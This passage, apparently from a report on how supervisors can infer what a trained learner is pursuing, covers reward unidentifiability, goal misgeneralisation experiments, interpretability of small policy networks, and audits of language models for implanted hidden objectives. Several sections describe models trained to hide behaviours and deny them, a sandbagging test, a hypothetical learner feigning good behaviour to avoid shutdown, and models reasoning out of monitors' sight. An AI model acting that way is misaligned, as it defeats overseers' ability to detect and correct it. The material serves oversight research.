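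Some differences between rewards never matter. Doubling all three numbers changes only the units, and adding 1 to each gives the learner the same extra reward wherever it goes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational* unidentifiability and argue it is superficial. A supervisor should worry only about what they call *experimental* unidentifiability, where rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment would lead to different behaviour in another, as in the blocked corridor.

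The added constant is harmless only if the learner cannot end the task early. Otherwise the extra reward can make it worthwhile to delay the end, much as the closeness bonus rewarded the robot arm for hovering.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions each kind of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited amounts.

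| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect maximiser, in every state | All rewards with the same best actions |
| Actions of a learner that takes better actions more often | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Total reward of each whole episode | Some forms of shaping, and rewards in places the learner cannot reach |
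| Comparisons of short clips by a judge who errs more often when the clips are close | Only the rewards of events that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of short clips by a judge who never errs | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |

A judge who sometimes errs gives more information than one who never does, because the error rate shows how close two clips are in value, while perfect comparisons show only which clip is better. For the same reason, a learner that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best.

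Most of these gaps do harm only when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all the usual kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy for the original environment, with error-free comparisons the main exception.

Suppose a robot slips half the time when it steps forward on a slippery floor. One reward gives it 1 point only for a successful step, and another gives it 1 point only for a slip. Both average half a point per attempt, so both lead to the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where the robot never slips, stepping forward earns 1 point under the first reward and nothing under the second.

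Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any expected value. The result applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, such as the robot arm's, which includes a penalty for collisions. A supervising model could therefore correctly predict every action the arm would take in the simulator and still have no guarantee about a real arm with more friction in its joints.

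This is a worst case because it treats every reward that fits the behaviour as possible, including perverse ones such as a reward for slipping. Training may well favour simpler rewards.

### Assumptions about competence

Simplicity is an obvious way to choose among explanations, but it cannot do the job alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent that may be bad at getting what it wants. They split the explanation of a policy $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into actions:

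$$p(R) = \pi$$

Without restrictions on the planner, the process that turns a reward into actions, every reward is consistent with every policy. A learner that runs to the right-hand wall may be trying to reach the wall, and doing so competently. It may be trying to avoid the wall but always choosing the worst possible action, or it may have no goal and simply run right. All three explanations predict the same actions in every level, so watching the learner in more environments does not help tell them apart.

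Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes an agent's policy needs only a few more symbols to become the explanation that the agent has no goal and just follows that policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite and always acts against what it wants, also adds very little length. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases has to contain much more detail, so it is likely to be longer than these degenerate explanations. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, but it seems right that an observer has to bring assumptions about rationality to the data.

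Their subject was human preferences, but a supervising model has more information about a trained network than anyone has about a stranger. It has the specified reward and can check that training raised it, so it is very unlikely that the learner always chooses the worst action. The assumption that the learner chooses well is weaker in new situations. If a learner runs past a coin in the middle of a level, it may be trying to reach the wall, or it may be trying to collect coins and failing to recognise one in an unusual place.

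Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it can learn to perform the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. This suggests a way to check the wall-runner's skills. If a few levels with coins in odd places are enough to teach it to collect coins anywhere, it probably had the necessary skills already and was using them for something else.

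### Goals that learners acquired in experiments

The theory shows only that a learner can acquire a wrong goal. In the five experiments summarised here, learners did so even though training rewarded the intended goal correctly. None of these learners writes text. Langosco and colleagues ran the first three experiments, and Shah and colleagues ran the other two.

| Task | Coincidence in training | Change in the test | What the learner did |
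|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | Only the goal is yellow, and only the goal is a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of cases |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
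| Collect apples, avoid monsters | Monsters almost always present, in episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knows the order | A partner that takes a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |

In the chest game, the learner sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen. Keys had predicted reward well during training and were easier to get than opened chests. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up substitute goals like this that correlate with the intended goal in training and are simpler or provide more frequent feedback.

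The learner in the sphere task received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect that it was following a bad partner. It kept following the partner anyway and scored far below a random policy. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing system that nobody had designed to fail this way.

A supervisor could easily overlook the problem in the monster task because the map, objects and rules stayed the same. Only the episodes were longer, and the learner created the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters. Training with episodes of 100 steps removed the problem. In a similar experiment, a learner earned reward by chopping trees that grow back more slowly when few are left. While the learner was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost every tree and earned almost no reward for a long period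 before it learned restraint. Two goals that once led to the same behaviour can therefore lead to different behaviour simply because the learner has become more skilled.

Language models can show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums. In each example, the model had to ask the user for two unknown numbers before it could work out the answer. When a new sum had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a question anyway, such as "What's 6?"

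None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it. To estimate how common it is, they suggest varying the features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them lead the learner to pursue a wrong goal.

### How many varied levels training needs

Breaking the coincidence in a small share of training levels can be enough to change the learner's behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels, and the learner ignored it much less often in the test. Larger shares reduced this further. In the maze, however, when the cheese could appear anywhere within a region in the upper right, the learner still relied on location until that region was quite large.

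*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute may not be enough. If the return in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels separate the two goals, a learner that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score, by an amount $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can therefore end with a learner that pursues the wrong goal. With 1 separating level in 1,000, the wall-runner loses at most 0.001 of the average score, and few training runs get that close to the maximum.

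Their remedy is to train on the levels where the learner falls furthest short. They measure this by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the learner trains on them. If the learner ignores the coin, levels with the coin in the middle produce high regret, so the adversary presents more of them. The adversary can do this without information about which wrong goal the learner has. In theory, if the learner's worst-case regret over all mixtures of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every such mixture, including the one it encounters after training.

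Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. With random sampling, separating levels had to make up about 10 per cent of training in two of the games and 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in a corner, every version of the adversarial method worked at 1 per cent. The most advanced version stores difficult levels, edits them at random and uses the best possible score for each. It worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

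That version uses the best possible score, which people seldom know. In practice, they substitute the highest score the learner has achieved in the level. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate worked so badly that the more flexible adversary did worse than random sampling. If the learner never happens to do well in a level, the estimated regret stays low, and the adversary passes over the very levels it should present.

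The method also needs a way to create the unusual levels and a correct reward in them. When training contained no separating levels, it worked only if the random edits could produce some. A language model might propose much better edits than a random process, but these experiments did not test this because their adversaries were simple algorithms.

Another approach lets the learner keep learning after the change. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a learner that first trained with the coin always on the right and then continued on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward information there. It learned to go for the coin, but to do so it still had to encounter levels where the coin was not at the wall.

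A learner can also ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on learners that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert, at a penalty, which action is best. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. Both ideas depend on the learner detecting that something is different. A network that ignores coins may not detect anything unfamiliar about a coin in the middle of a level. Several models may also agree on running past the coin, because the failures that Langosco and colleagues observed were consistent across random seeds.

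### Designing tests that separate goals

A supervising model can create situations that reveal more about a learner's objective instead of waiting for them to arise. Amin and Singh study this in theory, with an experimenter who can decide where each action leads and watch what the agent does. The experimenter first pairs up states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each round of choices halves the candidates for the most rewarding state, and the same procedure finds the least rewarding one. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the gamble's probabilities until the agent is indifferent.

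The experimenter can test all the states in parallel, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, the experimenter could estimate every reward to within 1 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest rewards using about 21 environments.

Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only add and remove walls in a maze of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After the experimenter watched the agent in a single maze, the best estimate of the rewards was wrong by more than 5 points for at least one cell. After 25 mazes with random walls, the largest error was 0.97. When an algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could, the largest error after 25 mazes was 0.27, and it matched the random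 method's final result after 16.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why a second environment helps so much. They assume an agent that takes better actions more often but keeps some randomness, with $\lambda$ setting how much. If $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, the rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly

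$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can assign any number to each state. In the three-cell corridor, there are six rewards to find, one for each combination of cell and action. The policy supplies three independent facts, namely the probability of stepping right in each cell, so three numbers remain free. The supervisor cannot tell whether the learner values a cell for itself or for where it leads.

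A second environment changes where the actions lead, and the same reward has to explain the behaviour in both. If the environments differ enough, the two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments with $n$ states each. The matrix for the combined equations, which have $2n$ unknowns, must have rank $2n - 1$, so that only the constant is left free. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same agent with two different discount factors also works. This is less practical for a trained network, since changing the discount factor normally means retraining it, which could change its goal.

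This is more optimistic than the slippery-floor result, partly because Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so it is the same whether a step succeeds or the agent slips. The optimistic results also assume that the agent acts optimally, or almost optimally, in every environment it is shown, which a trained network does not do. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting learner's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Anyone who applied these methods to that episode would conclude that the learner values the spot where it got stuck.

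Good tests therefore change as little as possible. Langosco and colleagues suspected that their CoinRun learner's objective was to move right, but an objective of reaching the end wall would have explained its behaviour just as well. To distinguish the two, they made the wall permeable so that the learner could walk through it.

| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to move right |
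|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin in the middle | Takes the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall that lets the learner through | No clear prediction | Stays at the wall | Goes through |

The learner reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This is strong evidence that the wall was not its goal, and a supervisor that tested only the coin's position would have missed it.

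Results also need a comparison with chance, because a learner that ignores coins will sometimes run into one. Suppose a coin-seeker collects a coin in the middle of a level 95 per cent of the time and a wall-runner does so 30 per cent of the time by accident. A single miss multiplies the odds in favour of the wall-runner by 14 (0.70 / 0.05). A single success multiplies the odds in favour of the coin-seeker by only about 3, and five successes in a row multiply them by about 300. Small differences from chance are hard to interpret. *CoinRun* points out that a learner may do slightly better than expected just because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava.

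Language models should be reasonably good at proposing such tests. They can read the task description, list features that stay the same in every training level, and draw on published examples of wrong goals. But each test can distinguish only the goals it was designed to distinguish. If 20 features are fixed in training and each could take one other value, there are 20 single changes to try, 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations in all. The list may also leave out the feature that matters. In the monster game, someone who thought only about the map and the objects would not have tried longer episodes.

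The supervisor must also be able to create a situation in which the possible objectives would lead to different behaviour. Rao and Advani's Manager, for instance, could not move the arm's targets or obstacles. A simulator may have no setting for a worn joint or a reflective floor, and nobody should test whether a real robot avoids people by putting people in its way. Shah and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants rather than whatever its user preferred. Before 2020, few testers would have thought to check the assistant's behaviour in a pandemic, and none could have created those conditions.

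Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical, much more capable learner that has a wrong goal but behaves well during training because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. Tests meant to distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one would fail if the learner recognised them as tests. This is hardly a concern for the robot arm, because its 14 inputs describe only the arm, the target and the obstacle.

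### Whether a small network has an objective

One can object that the arm's network has no objective to find. It computes two joint velocities from 14 numbers, and talk of a goal may add nothing to a description of that computation. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanation, in which the policy has no goal, would then be correct.

Shah and colleagues define a learner's goal by its behaviour alone and do not require the network to represent that goal internally. Under their definition, a learner's goals can also differ between settings. In the monster game, the learner trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples. Its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields".

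Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares two ways of predicting a learner's path. One assumes that the learner is pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a *device*, an arbitrary rule that assigns actions to states. If assuming a goal predicts the path better, the learner counts as goal-directed. They applied the test to two policies in a small grid world. The first went to where the goal used to be, and the second had memorised a route and acted randomly when it started elsewhere. The test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the first was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for the second. The test requires a list of possible goals, here every accessible square, and it quickly needs too much computation in larger environments.

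Even a learner that passes behavioural tests may not have a single goal. The CoinRun learner has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward and helps train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, but the actor went straight through the wall. If we assumed that the network stored a single objective, the critic and the actor would suggest different candidates for it, and both would be wrong.

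A supervisor does better to treat a learned objective as a summary of behaviour that must be tested in new situations. "Heads for the upper right" is a good summary of the robot arm's behaviour if it predicts where the arm goes among obstacles and targets that were not there before. If it predicts no better than a record of the arm's past movements, the supervisor should drop it. The summary is enough for many safety decisions, because an arm that always heads for the upper right will hit whatever is there, whether or not it has a goal in any deeper sense.

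The learner's objective matters for predicting what it will do when something gets in the way. If its usual route is blocked, a system that really pursues a location should find another, while a network that has only learned a habit of turning its joints in one direction will probably push against the obstacle or stop. A supervisor can also test this by blocking the route, and evidence from the network's weights and activations may help to explain the result. People can check from the records that the arm ended in the upper right in 96 of 100 scenes, wherever the target was. Saying that the arm is trying to get to the upper right also implies that it would find a way round an obstacle, so a supervising model should not make that claim in a report until it has blocked the way and watched what the arm does.

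## What the learner's internals and written reasoning add

Some supervising models can read the learner's weights and *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way from a state to an action, as well as watch its behavior. The weights determine the policy, so anyone with a copy of the network can calculate what it would do in a state that never came up in training. Rao and Advani's Manager had no way to move the robot arm's target, but with the weights of the arm's network, it could have entered 14 numbers describing a target in the lower left and calculated which way the joints would turn.

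This still covers only the states the supervisor identifies, and it doesn't explain why the learner acts as it does, though the learner's activations could help with that. For example, a network that recognises a coin but runs past it should still represent the coin's position somewhere in its activations.

### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such representations in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese always lay within the 5 × 5 squares in the upper right corner. The network has 3.5 million weights and takes an image of the maze as input.

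They first tested the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for path length. It seems to pursue the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so neither goal alone describes its behaviour.

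About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called *channels*, each with 16 × 16 values. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different parts of a maze and found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else.

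They could also steer the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They measured the typical probability of taking the correct next step on the direct path to the chosen square, which averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

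A supervisor could easily conclude too much from a partial result like this. If it disabled the 11 channels to make the network ignore cheese, the remaining mechanisms might still lead the network to it. Edits can also work in only one direction. Subtracting the activations that the cheese causes made the network seek cheese less, but adding them had no effect.

The study also depended on varying the learner's situation. Mini and colleagues already suspected that the learner had two goals, and they identified the cheese channels by moving the cheese. If the cheese had stayed in one corner square, a channel that tracks the cheese would have looked the same as one that marks the corner.

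### Reading a plan before the learner acts

A network's activations can also show what it is about to do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A box in the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network had no built-in planning procedure.

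For each square of the board, each of the network's three layers has 32 activations, written here as a list $g$. Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that compute a score for each possible answer $k$ and choose the highest:

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

One set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe has five possible answers and only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that read the board directly did far worse than probes that read the activations, which is good evidence that the network represents its future moves.

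The decoded moves usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network starts with a shorter route that cannot work and then switches to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves more closely.

They then changed the plan from outside. The vector $w_k$ from a trained probe points towards answer $k$, so adding it to the activations should make the network plan accordingly:

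$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one, and used this edit to push it towards the long one. For the player's path, the edit worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. For a box's path, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

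A supervisor might use this to stop the player before it pushes a box into a corner. But the probes need to be trained on examples of the learner's own behaviour, and they can decode a plan only if the network contains one. The robot arm's network is much simpler and may react to each state without planning.

A plan is also weak evidence of the objective behind it. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the decoded route would be the same whether the learner was heading for the coin or the wall.

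### Language models that read weights

In both of these studies, researchers put a good deal of work into a single network. A language model might do such work quickly and for many networks, and doubleAI's agent already reads a network's internal state during training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, tested how well GPT-6 Astra can read and edit weights directly. One experiment used four small networks, each trained on a simplified version of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway played on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received a network's 17,253 weights as text, with no tools, and had to name the game. It named all four correctly, and reported 99 per cent confidence for Breakout.

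Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a person could do this too. Each input belongs to one square of the grid and has a label for its role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of code can calculate how strongly the first layer responds to each square and draw the result as a heat map. For Breakout, the "agent" map shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves, and for Pac-Man, the "moving objects" map shows the maze.

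The size of the layers supports Goedecke's argument. There are 10 × 10 squares with five inputs each, and every input connects to 32 units. That gives 16,000 weights attached to labelled squares, about 93 per cent of the numbers Astra read. Doing the arithmetic without running code is still impressive, as Goedecke accepts, but the puzzle was fairly easy. It also doesn't require a leading model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a much smaller open model. It correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man in 46 to 65 minutes each, and was still working on Freeway when Willison published.

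Takehi and colleagues ran several other experiments, in which Astra's access varied widely. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) classify these experiments by what Astra could use and how strong the evidence is. The table gives the experiments that matter most for supervision.

| Learner | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
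|---|---|---|---|
| Four game-playing networks | 17,000 | Weights as text | Named all four games |
| Three image generators | 24,000 | Weights as text | Named all three shapes they draw |
| Controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | After its edit, success rose from 0 of 256 episodes to all 1,024 |
| Language model trained to flatter users | 270 million | Code for analysing the weights | Failed to identify it in four attempts |
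| The same | 270 million | Also attention patterns on texts of its choice | Identified it in three of three pairs |
| Language model that gets stuck in loops | 800 million | Code and a limited number of test runs | After its edit, the score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent |

The car controller is the closest of these to a robot arm. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, but the trained policy never did. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. That is enough to show that the edit worked for that one task, but the evidence came from driving the car, not from examining the weights.

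*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's repair of the looping language model amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra built that direction from short texts with and without repetition. The repair removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. Maier reports that the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

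The flattery experiment is more relevant to objectives, because Astra had to find a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than the name of its task. Astra failed when it could analyse only the weights. It gave three correct answers using attention patterns, which show which words a model draws on as it reads a text. That is encouraging, but guessing would produce the same result one time in eight.

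### From the name of the game to the objective

The people who trained a network normally know which game they trained it on, but they need to find out which of the goals compatible with that training it acquired. If Astra correctly identified the game as CoinRun from the weights of Langosco and colleagues' learner, that wouldn't distinguish the learner from one that goes for the coin wherever it lies, because the same answer would be correct for both.

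A correct name can also come with a wrong description. In the experiment with image generators, Astra named the shapes correctly but drew them as outlines, while the networks produce filled shapes. This error hardly matters for a circle, but a similar one in describing a controller could confuse "slows down near people" with "slows down near large objects".

Weights can be harder to interpret for a robot arm than for Breakout. The arm's network has 14 inputs, two layers of 128 units and two outputs, which gives it about 18,700 weights, almost the same number as the Breakout network. But nearly nine tenths of them connect one hidden layer to the other, where there are no input labels to show what a unit represents. Weights on the labelled inputs can also mislead. Suppose the target stayed in almost the same place throughout training. Nothing in ordinary training would push the weights on the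 target's position to zero, because a nearly constant input does no harm. A supervisor might see large weights there and conclude that the arm steers by the target, although the network never learned to.

A better test would use pairs of networks trained on the same game, one with the coin always at the wall and the other with the coin in random places. The language model would use the weights to identify which network ignores the coin. Researchers would find the correct answers by moving the coin and watching both networks. Guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten pairs right. If the language model did well, supervisors could use its readings of the weights to decide which behavioural tests to run first, particularly with real robots, where every test takes time.

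Weight reading has had at least one exactly verifiable success. In another of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra analysed three small language models and found the parts that copy earlier text. Its list matched measurements of the running models with no false positives. Maier points out that Astra used a published method. This suggests that a supervising model can already apply known methods reliably when the question is precise. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of what an objective looks like in the weights.

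### Audits with a known answer

Researchers test audits of language-model learners by training an objective or behaviour into a model and asking auditors who do not know it to find it. The auditors can then check their answer, which is impossible with an objective that arose by itself.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even where those scores were wrong. Four teams investigated it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Access seems to have helped, but the comparison is weak because only one team lacked it, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

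Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it many more models to investigate, 56 in all. Each was a version of the same 70-billion-parameter language model, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Some learned the behaviour from sample conversations, others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

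In each audit, the agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every model and set of tools.

In its basic form, the agent could only chat with the model. Three further tools let it write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside a conversation. The agent either wrote the inputs for these tools itself or had a helper model write a large and varied set.

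| Tools in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three unusual formats, inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text, inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User's next message, inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Start of the answer, inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of another auditing agent's conversations | 30.9% |
| Activation steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

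The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for one group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for the matching models that had learned from conversations. Steering towards honesty clearly made results worse.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise, or had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. A supervising model with full access to a learner could fail in the same ways. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools.

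A clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58 per cent of these behaviours and never raises a false alarm. Of 200 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour, and 42 of those pass. The 100 models without one also pass. So 42 of the 142 models that pass, or about 30 per cent, have a hidden behaviour.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms, which are likely in practice. All of its models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to identify one. An agent that always produces ten guesses would also produce ten for a model without one.

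### Implanted and natural objectives

Researchers can use implanted objectives to compare tools and to show that a method fails. If an auditor cannot find an implanted secret loyalty, nobody should rely on it to find a subtler one. Success is harder to interpret because it may depend on traces left by the implanting. The best tool in AuditBench found the behaviour in over 80 per cent of audits when the model had learned it from documents. When models had learned the same behaviours from conversations, the gains over plain chat were much smaller and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. If results carry over so poorly between two ways of implanting the same behaviour, they may carry over even less to an objective that nobody implanted.

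Natural objectives can also be less definite. Each AuditBench model has one behaviour that fits in a sentence, and an auditor either finds it or does not. The maze network learned two goals, the second unintended, and they change with the distance to the cheese. An auditor that answered only "cheese" or only "corner" would be partly right.

Small learners should be easier to audit than these models in one respect, because a maze network is not trained to deny what it is doing and has no means of doing so. However, the tools that worked best on AuditBench are useless for a controller, because they rely on stepping outside a conversation or having the model continue a text. Auditors can only vary the controller's situation and examine its activations.

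### A proposal for a trained overseer

In AuditBench, the agent is a general language model with a set of tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan by Transluce, an AI research organisation, to train a model specifically for such work. Transluce intends to test the plan in stages. The finished system is meant to answer questions about a particular "subject model", such as whether that model has an objective it would not reveal if asked.

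The overseer would train on a very large number of experiments on the subject model, each written as a Python program. A program can change the model's input, activations or weights and then measure its outputs or activations. The overseer would learn to predict some of a program's results from the others. Later stages would reward it for solving harder oversight tasks and teach it to turn plain-English questions into programs.

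In Steinhardt's example, the program tests whether a model *sandbags*, or deliberately performs below its ability. It gives the model 20 tasks, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another language model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The overseer has to find kinds of task for which this happens, and people can then run the program to check.

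This approach is attractive because running a program shows what it outputs, so the training data cannot be wrong. An overseer trained this way would have to make claims that others can test, which is clearly better than a fluent explanation. But a program can be correct and still answer a different question from the one people asked. For instance, the rating model might prefer longer answers, and the label might simply make the subject model write shorter ones.

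A program that tests whether a learner "has an objective it would not admit to" is even harder to write. It needs a list of possible objectives and of situations in which they lead to different results. Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined oversight question can be written as a program of this kind, but people would still have to define the question. The overseer could help by proposing candidate objectives and predicting which of thousands of experiments are worth running.

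The same approach could work for a controller, whose experiments are easy to run and precise. A program could move the coin, block a route or edit a channel, then record where the learner goes. But the learner keeps changing during training, so an overseer that had studied an earlier version might give outdated answers.

### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Many language-model learners write out their reasoning before they act, which gives their supervisor an additional kind of evidence that the robot arm's network does not provide. For example, a coding agent may write that it is going to copy the expected answers, so its supervisor does not have to guess.

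Even a language model's written reasoning may be incomplete. One question on Steinhardt's list is whether the reasoning produces the model's answer or justifies one already reached. A supervisor could test this by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. If so, this ability will probably grow as models improve, even if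 nobody trains for it.

*What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) gives an informal example. Eam and Skye saved a picture of a playing card as a plain list of colour values, without its width or height, and asked Astra what the file was. Astra could open the file but use no other tools. It guessed the jack of spades, and did so again with a slightly narrower version of the picture. To do this, it had to work out where each row of the picture began. Eam and Skye worry that models can do a good deal of such computation where no monitor can read it.

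The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which fits the modest results of activation tools in AuditBench. A capable learner may also behave differently when it infers that it is being tested.

A controller doesn't write out its reasoning, so the only written account of what it does comes from the supervising model. That model might report that a robot arm "locates the target and then plans a path round the obstacle". People can test this claim on the controller's network by changing only the inputs that describe the target and checking whether the joint velocities change. If they stay the same, the account is wrong, however well it fits the arm's past episodes.

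## Errors and objectives of the supervising model

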